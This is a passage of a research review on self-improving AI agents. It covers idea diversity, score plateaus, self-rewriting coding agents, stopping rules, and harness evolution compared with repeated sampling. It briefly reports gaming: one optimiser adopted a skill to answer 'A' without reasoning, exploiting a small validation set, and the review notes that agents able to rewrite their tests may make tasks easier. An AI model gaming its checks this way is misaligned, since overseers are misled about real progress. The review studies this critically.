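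The difference came from the first idea in each session. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. A single idea already counts for three categories, so the GPT-5.6 Sol sessions began with almost the same product. After the first idea, people and GPT-4o added new categories at the same slow rate, about one per idea. An agent that opens a fresh session for each new task is more like the 99 separate GPT-4o sessions than one long session, because each of its tasks is a first idea.

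Research agents show the same tendency. *ResearchGym* (2026) examined more than 20 runs on one machine-learning problem and found that every method followed the same template. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), ideas from AI agents had an average breadth of 0.554 within a research area, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The gap is only 7.5%, and part of it may come from uniform wording, because Deng and colleagues found that text-similarity measures exaggerate the difference between people and models.

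People also become less original as they keep working on a problem. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tracked novelty over nine successive attempts at machine-learning tasks and found that it fell by 0.074 per attempt for an agent using GPT-5 and by 0.059 for human competitors. The agents explored more unusual solutions than medal-winning humans did, but this had less effect on their results, so more novelty alone would not have helped them much.

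*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,000 automated experiments. The variety of designs collapsed as the agents converged on one successful vision model, then recovered when the system set aside part of its budget for different designs. An agent optimising a single score may be right to stay with what works, but an agent that is supposed to keep acquiring new abilities needs a rule like this to make it try something different.

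### Archives, outside material and other agents

The simplest way to keep an agent from repeating tasks is to record past ones. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent often repeated a task because it had saved the result but not the task itself. Tasks varied most when the agent stored the task, the action and the outcome together.

A record doesn't guarantee variety, though. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) recreated Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 to about 2016. Users picked a favourite from a set of images, got a new set of mutated versions, and eventually published one to a shared archive for others to build on. The researchers replaced the users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was shown 100 archived pictures at the start of each session. After 2,000 sessions, the archive was full of near-copies, including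 dozens of similar foxes and fishbones. The table shows how widely the pictures were spread, judged by their appearance and by model-written captions.

| Who chose the pictures | Spread by appearance | Spread by caption |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of selections random | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini with 10 personas | 0.605 | 0.698 |
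| Gemini with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Gemini's pictures were more recognisable than random ones but hardly more varied. Showing the model more of its own session didn't reliably help. When shown ten earlier turns instead of one, it produced many nearly identical pictures of soda cans.

Personas, short descriptions of a character for the model to play, worked only in large numbers. With ten personas, each character kept returning to its own part of the archive. One looking for the colour of terracotta clay published a long series of plain reddish squares. With 1,000, the spread came close to that of the human archive, but 10% to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, which may have inflated the scores.

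In the fitness study, randomly chosen personas such as a retired politician raised GPT-4o's count from 89 combinations to 208, matching the human figure. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised it only to 164. Deng and colleagues think ordinary personas work better because they have less in common with each other, so each session starts somewhere different. *Tool-R0* (2026) gets a similar effect by putting a randomly drawn subject, number of tools and number of steps in the prompt, so its variety also comes from outside the model.

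Using several agents helps only to a limited extent. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, ideas from different models had a breadth of 0.570, which closes only about a third of the gap to human papers. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) found that ten parallel agents with the same prompt concentrated on relatively few ideas. Separate runs can still be useful to each other. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), runs with the same model and starting point settled on different ideas and levelled off at very different scores, so the system lets a stuck run borrow from the others. If another run of the same model gets past a plateau, that plateau is evidently not the model's ceiling.

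Resource2Skill's large gain on uncovered tasks came from outside documents, but an agent has to look for them. The prompts in *ResearchGym* strongly encouraged agents to search the literature, but the agents rarely did.

The environment can also supply variety. In *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 explores AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and invents practice tasks for the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4 first completes each task itself to make sure it is feasible. It then revises any task that is too easy, meaning GPT-5.4-mini never fails, or too hard, meaning GPT-5.4-mini fails eight times. The system keeps a lesson drawn from a failure if it helps the weaker model succeed three times in a row.

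After 90 practice sessions on invented tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on separate test tasks rose from 44.3% to 60.2%. The same method with human-written practice tasks reached 60.8%, so the invented tasks were practically as good in this environment. Surveying the apps first spread the tasks across them and made the process much cheaper, but didn't clearly improve the lessons.

More than half of the peak gain came from the first five sessions, as one would expect if a few lessons cover most of a small environment. After 90 sessions the success rate fell. Edy and colleagues attribute the drop to the step that merges the lessons, which began to introduce errors about when some of them apply. New tasks were still arriving, so the decline came from poor maintenance of the lessons rather than a shortage of tasks.

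### When the problem needs changing

An agent with an endless supply of tasks may still get stuck if it always has to state its answers in the same form. The clearest example comes from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which studied systems that use a language model to write and rewrite programs to find better solutions to mathematical problems.

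One problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a combination of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For symmetric functions where neither f(0) nor f̂(0) is positive, there is a constant C such that

A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C.

Any suitable function gives an upper limit for C, so the aim is to find one that makes the product as small as possible. The searches used functions of the form

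f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²),

where the H₄ₙ are standard polynomials and only the first four coefficients, α₀ to α₃, could differ from zero.

AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues ran an open-source system called ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods, and all three also stopped at 0.3521. The researchers then changed the formulation, rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowing eight coefficients instead of four. With the same budget of $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

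The old bound fits the definition of a ceiling well. Very different search methods stopped at the same value, and they passed it as soon as someone changed one part of the system, the formulation, while keeping the same models. However, the team reformulated only one of their nine problems, and some of the others may have no better formulation.

The search systems could not make the change themselves, because the program that checked their answers accepted only the old form. Gideoni and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet observed such a system reformulating its problem. Later systems can edit more of their own set-up. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrites the code of an optimisation method and a second rewrites both agents' instructions. The resulting methods beat human designs on three kinds of problem. But the test problems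 came from existing collections, so the agents improved their search methods without changing the problems they were solving.

Going from four coefficients to eight is a simple idea, and a current model could very likely suggest it if the system allowed it. For this problem, the check could accept any function, confirm that it meets the conditions and calculate the product directly. An agent could then try any formulation, because every valid function gives a bound on the same constant.

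Most tasks that an agent chooses for itself have no fixed question to check them against. An agent that can rewrite both the task and the test may make the task easier. OMNI-EPIC deliberately does this when its robot fails. That is reasonable for practice, but it would make a rising count of solved tasks a poor measure of progress.

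## How gains change over long runs

Studies of long runs usually track scores on a fixed test from round to round, because the number of self-chosen tasks is a poor measure of progress. Different explanations of progress predict different score curves, so the shape of the curve matters.

### Three kinds of growth

Suppose the first round of learning raises an agent's score by 8 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before. The gains are then 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the total never passes 16. More generally, if the first gain is g and each gain is r times the last, with r below 1, the total stays below

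g / (1 − r).

If an agent gains 8 points every round, its score rises in a straight line. If each gain is larger than the last, say by 20%, its progress accelerates and the curve bends upwards. Skill libraries would produce this acceleration if each skill made the next ones easier to learn.

| Rounds | Each gain half the last | Gains of 8, 8/2, 8/3, … | Equal gains | Each gain 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
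| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 16 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 24 | 29.1 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 40 | 59.5 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 23.4 | 80 | 207.7 |

Shrinking gains don't always mean there is a ceiling. In the third column, the gains shrink every round, yet the total eventually passes any level, reaching about 41 after 100 rounds. After three rounds, this curve is only 0.7 points above the one that levels off at 16. A score based on 200 tasks has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so a short run isn't enough to tell the two curves apart.

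A score capped at 100% also makes it harder to tell whether an agent's improvement is speeding up or slowing down. If an agent starts at 3% and its odds of success double every round, its scores will be roughly 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97%. The gains grow until the agent reaches 50% and shrink after that, although its odds keep doubling. The same agent would seem to accelerate on a hard test and stall on an easy one. All three kinds of growth flatten out close to 100%. To tell them apart, researchers need a harder test or a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the longest task the agent can finish.

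### Testing whether new proposals still help

A flat score can also hide what the agent is trying. When a validation check rejects a proposal, the score stays the same whether the proposal was nearly good enough or useless. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) therefore look at every proposal, including the rejected ones, in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*

Their method works like a series of bets that new proposals now gain less than one point on average. For each validation task, let X be 1 if the proposal solves it and the current version fails, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the two do equally well. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it, task by task, by

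1 + λ(0.01 − X),

where λ, at most 0.5, sets the size of the bet. With the largest bet, a newly solved task roughly halves the gambler's wealth, a newly failed one raises it by half, and an unchanged one adds 0.5%. A new gambler joins in every round, so that early progress doesn't hide a later stall. The run stops when any gambler's wealth reaches 20. With 200 validation tasks and no change on any of them, this takes about three rounds. The system then goes back to the version it had just before the richest gambler joined.

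Yin and colleagues applied this rule to SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly edits a skill document for a fixed model. In a run with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the question-answering test SearchQA, the rule stopped SkillOpt at round 4 of 40 and selected the version from round 1. That version scored 82.43% on 1,400 unseen questions, compared with 82.00% for the version the full run selected. Stopping early used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run. The table shows the results on unseen questions for this and six other runs.

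| Test and model | Stopped at round | Before learning | Version chosen | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 of 40 | 77.2% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-32B | 12 of 40 | 66.4% | 73.1% | 72.9% |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 40 | 69.8% | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| School mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 of 40 | 84.0% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| School mathematics, Qwen3-32B | 8 of 40 | 78.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
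| School mathematics, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 of 40 | 24.4% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| OfficeQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 of 16 | 14.5% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

These runs look much more like the curve with a limit than steady growth. In four of the seven, the chosen version came from the first round. The later rounds may still have helped. None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant alone, but the full run scored 0.8 to 1.6 points higher in all three mathematics experiments. The mathematics scores were also close to 100%, where any curve would flatten. SearchQA is better evidence of a plateau because its scores levelled off at around 73% to 82%.

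A late jump in the score can be misleading too. On LiveMath, a mathematics test, SkillOpt improved early and then made little progress for a long time. In round 16, it accepted a skill with the instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. The validation set had only 18 questions, and "A" was the correct answer unusually often, so the score rose sharply. On a chart, the rise would look like the end of a plateau. The stopping rule would have ended the run at round 8.

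Some plateaus do end, as Yin and colleagues warn. In a run on spreadsheet tasks, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11, and their stopping rule never ended the run. But the rule assumes that once proposals stop being worthwhile, they never become worthwhile again. It also guarantees only that, while worthwhile gains continue, a false alarm takes at least 20 rounds on average, so it could easily stop a 40-round run too early. The rule is a sensible way to save money, but an alarm doesn't prove that the system has reached a ceiling.

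### Agents that rewrite their own code

SkillOpt changes only a skill document, and the program that edits the document never improves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this limitation by having coding agents rewrite themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help; *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses a test instead of a proof.

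Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but it can choose any of them. A model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. The most promising agents on SWE-bench Verified get a longer test with 200 tasks. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

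The underlying models stayed fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14% to 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the system had picked the agent that did best on the smaller set.

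Three control experiments help to explain the rise:

- **Fixed improver:** The original agent wrote every change, so better agents never got to edit code. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off.
- **No archive:** Each new agent replaced the last one, as long as it could still edit code. On SWE-bench, this version made very little progress, because one bad change made later ones harder.
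- **Best agent only:** The system always chose the top scorer as the parent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on the small Polyglot set.

The full system scored 10 points higher on SWE-bench with the same models, so the plateau at the lower score was not the models' ceiling. Progress sometimes depended on agents that were worse than their parents. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two such agents, at iterations 4 and 56.

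The fixed-improver result is the best evidence here that learning to edit code better leads to further gains, but it doesn't show that the gains kept growing. The first agent could only view or replace whole files. Later versions learned to view selected lines and replace short passages, which is an improvement that can be made only once. The final agent also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose between them, so some of the improvement came from extra computation.

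The published curve shows only the best score so far, so chance also inflates it. If 80 equally good agents each solved 30% of tasks on average, the best score on a 60-task test would be about 44%. Retesting the leading agents on 200 tasks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The improvements may also have been specific to the model. The best Polyglot agent roughly doubled o3-mini's score, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the original agent. The best SWE-bench agent transferred much better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits their system and that it is an open question whether longer runs would bring further gains. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

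### Rewriting the method of improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model follows a fixed prompt written by people when it studies the logs and proposes a change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too, by combining an agent that does the task with an improver that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The system still can't change the model, the tests or, in the main experiments, how it chooses parents.

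The improver starts with an instruction to modify any part of the code. In some runs, it built a record of scores and a memory of what had worked. One note compared three generations of an agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. Generation 55 was too harsh and generation 64 was better balanced, but a later correction went too far, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers.

Making the improver editable gave about the same gain as the original system on Polyglot, but it helped more in other areas. Over 100 iterations, median accuracy at predicting acceptance across five runs rose from 0 to 0.710 (95% confidence interval 0.590 to 0.750). The original system's median was 0, but a version with a prompt that people had adapted to the new tasks reached 0.590, which was not significantly worse than the editable system's result.

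The researchers tested whether an agent had become better at improving by moving it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improver and let it create agents for 50 iterations. Improvement@50 is how much higher the best new agent scores on test tasks than the starting agent. The system picks the best new agent using separate validation tasks. The table gives the median of five runs.

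| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The improver carried something useful into the new domain, but the size of the gain is misleading. The starting agents scored 0 simply because they didn't give their answers in the required format. The underlying model already had some ability to grade mathematics, so most of the gain may have come from fixing the format. The experiment shows that the experienced improver could get past an obstacle that usually stopped the original one, but not that it makes faster progress once both are past it.

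In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations and let the improver keep changing. Agents that started with the earlier improvements reached 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), and those that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant. The first group improved faster at first, but the second had nearly caught up by the end.

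The two runs seem to be approaching the same level from different starting points. If improvements compounded, one would expect the early lead to grow, or at least to last. Gains do become harder to achieve at higher scores, as the researchers point out, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate lead. The researchers say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

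A human-written grader scored 0.670 on the same test, which gives some idea of how much room for improvement was left. When the system started from that grader and an experienced improver, it reached 0.700 after 200 iterations. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The system could still improve on a good starting point, but the gain was much smaller than the gain from a starting score of 0.

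### Optimising the same agent twice

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) examines whether an already optimised agent can be optimised again when new tasks arrive. It uses hard tasks from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the first round, each optimiser could run an agent 200 times on 12 tasks while improving it. The researchers then tested each agent on the same 12 tasks and 10 new ones. In the second round, each optimiser had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

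The underlying model was GPT-5.5 throughout. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt, and Meta Harness rewrites the code around the model. RELAI-VCL can change both, and it rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI.ai, which built RELAI-VCL, so they were testing their own product against two rivals.

| Optimiser | 12 tasks, after first round | 22 tasks, after first round | 22 tasks, after second round |
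|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

On the full set of 22 tasks, each optimiser followed a different pattern. GEPA lost 2.3 points in the first round and gained 18.2 in the second. Meta Harness gained 11.4 and then lost 9.1. RELAI-VCL had the highest score at every stage, but its gain shrank from 15.9 points in the first round to 4.6 in the second.

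GEPA's second gain was larger than its first, but this doesn't show that its learning was accelerating. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly through added lessons about particular tasks, and it did poorly on the new tasks until it practised on them. The study had no third set of unseen tasks, so it can't show whether anything the agents learned in the second round would help them on other tasks.

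Meta Harness may have transferred best to new tasks. RELAI-VCL solved 65% of attempts at the 10 new tasks after the first round. The paper doesn't report this figure for Meta Harness, but Meta Harness's scores on the 12 old tasks and on all 22 imply about 70%. If so, RELAI-VCL's lead at that stage came from the tasks it had practised on. Every change Meta Harness proposed in the second round made the agent worse, so keeping the old agent would have avoided the loss.

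The numbers are very small. With two attempts per task, RELAI-VCL's second gain is two more successes out of 44. The optimisers also differed in which parts of the agent they could change, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting harmful edits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two rounds are not enough and call for tests with many more rounds.

### Is there any sign of acceleration?

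None of these studies demonstrates acceleration, and the longest run lasted 200 iterations. They don't rule it out either, because measuring a change in the rate of improvement takes much more data than measuring improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20% to 50%. If a run with that rise were tested on separate sets of 200 tasks at the start, middle and end, the gains in the two halves would have to differ by about 16 points, for example 7 in the first half and 23 in the second, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Using the same tasks each time would help, as would repeating the whole run.

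The most promising curve comes from *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026). The system resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, but agents from different branches share their experience. It reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a version without sharing that created the same number of agents. Weng and colleagues report that the system pulled ahead especially in the middle and later stages, and suggest that by then it had built up more ideas to combine.

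The SWE-bench and Polyglot runs switched to a stronger model partway through, so a steeper curve after the switch could simply reflect the better model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the agents and attempted the tasks for the first two thirds of the SWE-bench run and the first half of the Polyglot run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over for the rest. The comparison between the two systems is fairer because both switched at the same point. It supports the value of sharing experience, but it doesn't show that either system's gains accelerated.

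Another way to look for compounding is to measure how much it helps to let the improver itself improve. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) had agents edit their own code for ten generations, using records of earlier editing sessions but no benchmark results. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the edits. Letting the improver evolve raised the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.7 points with GPT models and 2.9 with DeepSeek models. These gains amount to four and seven more successes out of 240 attempts, which could be chance. The researchers tested only the final agents, so it is unclear whether the benefit was growing.

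The GPT agents' edits in later generations suggest why better self-editing may not improve results elsewhere. At first, the agents added broadly useful features, such as replacing exact passages of text and viewing selected lines of a file. From the sixth generation on, they spent most of their effort on a tool for reading records of earlier editing sessions, adding filters, output limits and links between tool calls and results. The tool may have made them better at studying their own past edits, but they used it on none of the 269 benchmark tasks.

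## Growth compared with search at equal cost

An agent that learns over many rounds makes many attempts at its tasks, and extra attempts can raise a score without any learning. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, its chance of at least one success in five independent tries is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. An agent that makes five tries, rewrites its skills between them, and keeps the best result would therefore reach about 83% even if the new skills made no difference.

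An agent's score may rise because the agent is gaining abilities, or because it is using more attempts to find what its fixed model could already do. Researchers can separate these explanations with a matched budget, which gives every method the same number of attempts and the same feedback. If simply repeating attempts does just as well, the rising score is not evidence of learning.

The jump from 30% to 83% also assumes that every task is equally hard. A model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 30%, however often it tries. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. In *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a blog post, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 89 command-line tasks five times each. It solved 52 on every attempt, 21 on some attempts and 16 on none. Its average success rate was about 66%. With that chance on every task, it would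 have solved 99.5% of them at least once, but it solved only 73, or 82%.

A model then revised the agent's harness without seeing any test results. The best version scored 76.5% in single attempts, up from 65.9%. Improvement on the 21 unreliable tasks could account for the whole gain, so the agent may have become more reliable without solving anything new. That is still useful to someone who only gets one answer. But the estimate is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of dozens of set-ups by score on the same tasks, and wrote part of the winning skill after studying failures on them.

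### Five attempts each

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods, each given five attempts per task, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repaired 28 of the benchmark's tasks. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the same harness. Sequential refinement shows the agent a summary of its previous attempt before it tries again. Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks after each round, and harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. Every method started with a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line.

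The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without tests, parallel sampling has the model pick one of its attempts, and the other methods return a final attempt. With tests, the agent sees whether each one passed, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
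| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution came last of the four methods in both columns. Without tests, it did no better than a single attempt with the starting harness. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% with the starting harness in one experiment and 56.9% in the other.

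When tests were available, almost the whole gap between harness evolution and parallel sampling came from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of tasks with harness evolution and 74.1% with parallel sampling. For the two stronger models, the methods performed about the same on average. Editing the shared harness seems to have hurt GPT-5.4 mini and made little difference to the others.

Wang and colleagues also report that the best evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks in single attempts, compared with 67.6% for the starting harness. This gain of 2.1 points is small, especially as the system chose the evolved harness by its results on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues contrast the 69.7% with 82.0% for parallel sampling, but that comparison is unfair because the 82.0% counts the best of five attempts.

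Sequential refinement did better than parallel sampling when the agent could see test results, so carrying information from one attempt to the next helped. But the agent learned only about a single task and kept nothing it could use on other tasks.

The gains also depended heavily on the verifier. The models gained 4.1 points over a single attempt when they chose among their own five attempts, less than a third of the 14.4 points they gained when the choice was based on tests.

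Giving Opus 4.6 ten attempts instead of five didn't change the overall result. Without tests, no method clearly improved. With tests, the first five attempts raised the score from 70% to between 83% and 90%, depending on the method, and the next five added only 3 to 5 points. Plain sampling leveled off in much the same way as the methods that edit the harness, so a plateau doesn't show that an agent was learning and then stopped.

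### Did the evolved harness help on new tasks?

Unlike the other three methods, which produce answers, harness evolution produces a harness that an agent can reuse, so Wang and colleagues also tested it on held-out tasks. The system revised the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others, and then attempted the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the starting harness and the evolved one. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

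With two runs on 34 tasks, a single attempt moves the score by 1.5 points, so these changes are negligible. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing between harnesses. The test is good evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one, because a test this small could have missed a real gain of several points.

The edits were sensible. Harness evolution first added rules about producing output early and rechecking the requirements, then added code that reminded the agent how many turns it had left. A competent agent does most of this anyway. Harness scaling mainly stored fixes for the current task, such as which version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues note that an agent could often rediscover these fixes within one attempt. A set of hard tasks remained unsolved.

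Terminal-Bench may also be a poor benchmark for measuring gains from a better harness, since a model needs only a command line and a basic prompt for most of the tasks it can solve. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), where agents designed other agents, the best designs for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench were simple loops with a few tools.

### Games that reward a better harness

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result with games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games in which the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. For each level an agent completes, the score is

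(human moves / agent moves)²,

with a cap slightly above human performance. An agent that needs twice as many moves as a human therefore gets a quarter of the points. Each agent had up to 2,000 moves per game. The search baseline was sequential refinement with a fixed harness, and the alternative was harness scaling, which adapts the harness to one game. The table gives average scores, with the number of levels completed per game in brackets, out of an average of 7.3.

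| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 (4.5) | 21.1 (3.5) |
| Memory | 59.3 (5.4) | 25.9 (4.6) |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 (6.2) | 38.2 (4.8) |

When the whole harness could be changed, both scores rose by about 80%. The number of completed levels rose by less than 40%, because much of the gain in the scores came from using fewer moves.

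Some of the new tools let agents pass levels where they had been stuck. One game requires matching symbols that may be rotated or mirrored. When GPT-5.6 Terra could edit only a memory, it misread the symbols and used 1,320 moves on the second level without solving it. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compares the symbols exactly and solved the level in 32 moves. More attempts with only a memory would probably have been a very inefficient way to solve the level.

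The two agents had the same budget of moves, but reasoning and running tools didn't count toward it. Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 130 times per game. In one puzzle, its program searched through sequences of moves before the agent made any of them, and this search didn't count as moves. The agent with tools may therefore have used far more computation than the one without.

The test on EdgeBench, a benchmark of long tasks, is stricter in this respect. In its five game tasks, the agent writes a program that plays, for example, the dungeon game NetHack or a theme-park simulation. Both methods had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall. It did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and game.

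Editing the harness sometimes slowed progress at first. After two hours in a transport game, GPT-5.4 had scored 20.6 with harness scaling and 49.5 without it. After 12 hours, harness scaling was still slightly behind, at 50.5 compared with 51.6. In the theme-park game, Opus 4.8 reached 38.4 within two hours with its fixed harness and made no further progress in the remaining ten. With harness scaling, it started lower but finished at 47.8, so the plateau at 38.4 was not the model's ceiling.

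These experiments support the first reading more than the Terminal-Bench results do, but only within a single game. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether tools from one game help in another, as they would need to in a growing skill library. They also didn't try parallel sampling on the games, although it was the best method on Terminal-Bench without tests.

### Paying once or paying every time

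A comparison at a matched budget can undervalue an agent that learns. The agent develops a better harness once and can then use it for years, while sampling five times takes five attempts on every future task.

The held-out test used 55 tasks to revise and choose the harness, so five rounds come to 275 attempts. If one attempt with the new harness were then as good as five with the old one, the agent would save four attempts per task and make up the 275 after 69 tasks, which a coding assistant might handle in a morning.

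But the objection depends on the harness improving results on new tasks. In this test it didn't, so reusing it would not make up for the resources spent developing it. The objection is stronger when agents use tools heavily within one long task, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where they ran each tool they wrote about ten times.

A better harness can also cost more to run. If designing an agent costs C₀, each task costs c and the agent solves a share a of n tasks, the cost per correct answer is

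(C₀ + n c) / (n a).

Suppose the old agent costs $1 per task and solves 60% of them, which comes to $1.67 per correct answer. Finding a new design costs $300, about what Gideoni and colleagues report for one published search. If the new design solves 70% of tasks at the same $1 per task, it breaks even after 1,800 tasks. If it solves 70% but costs $1.20 per task, it never breaks even, because each correct answer costs $1.71 before counting the search.

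*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) found that automatically designed agents cost more to run on average than the agents the search had started from. *MetaAgent* (2025), however, found that designing one team of agents for a whole type of task cost less than designing a new team for every case. The automatically designed team also used fewer tokens in operation than a team designed by people, but that comparison covered only 11 tasks, too few to show how far the savings extend.

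### Random sampling against program search

The same question arises for systems that improve programs instead of harnesses. Gideoni and colleagues showed that reformulating an inequality helped more than any search method they tried. They also compared the methods on nine mathematical problems. The simplest method samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, then prompts the model for more programs using a random selection of those that ran. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search. ShinkaEvolve is more elaborate. It selects promising programs and uses several models to modify them.

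Each method had $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve, in the last column, probably had a much larger budget. An arrow shows whether lower or higher is better.

| Problem | Independent samples | Samples in batches | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
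| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions ↑ | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
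| Circle packing ↑ | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

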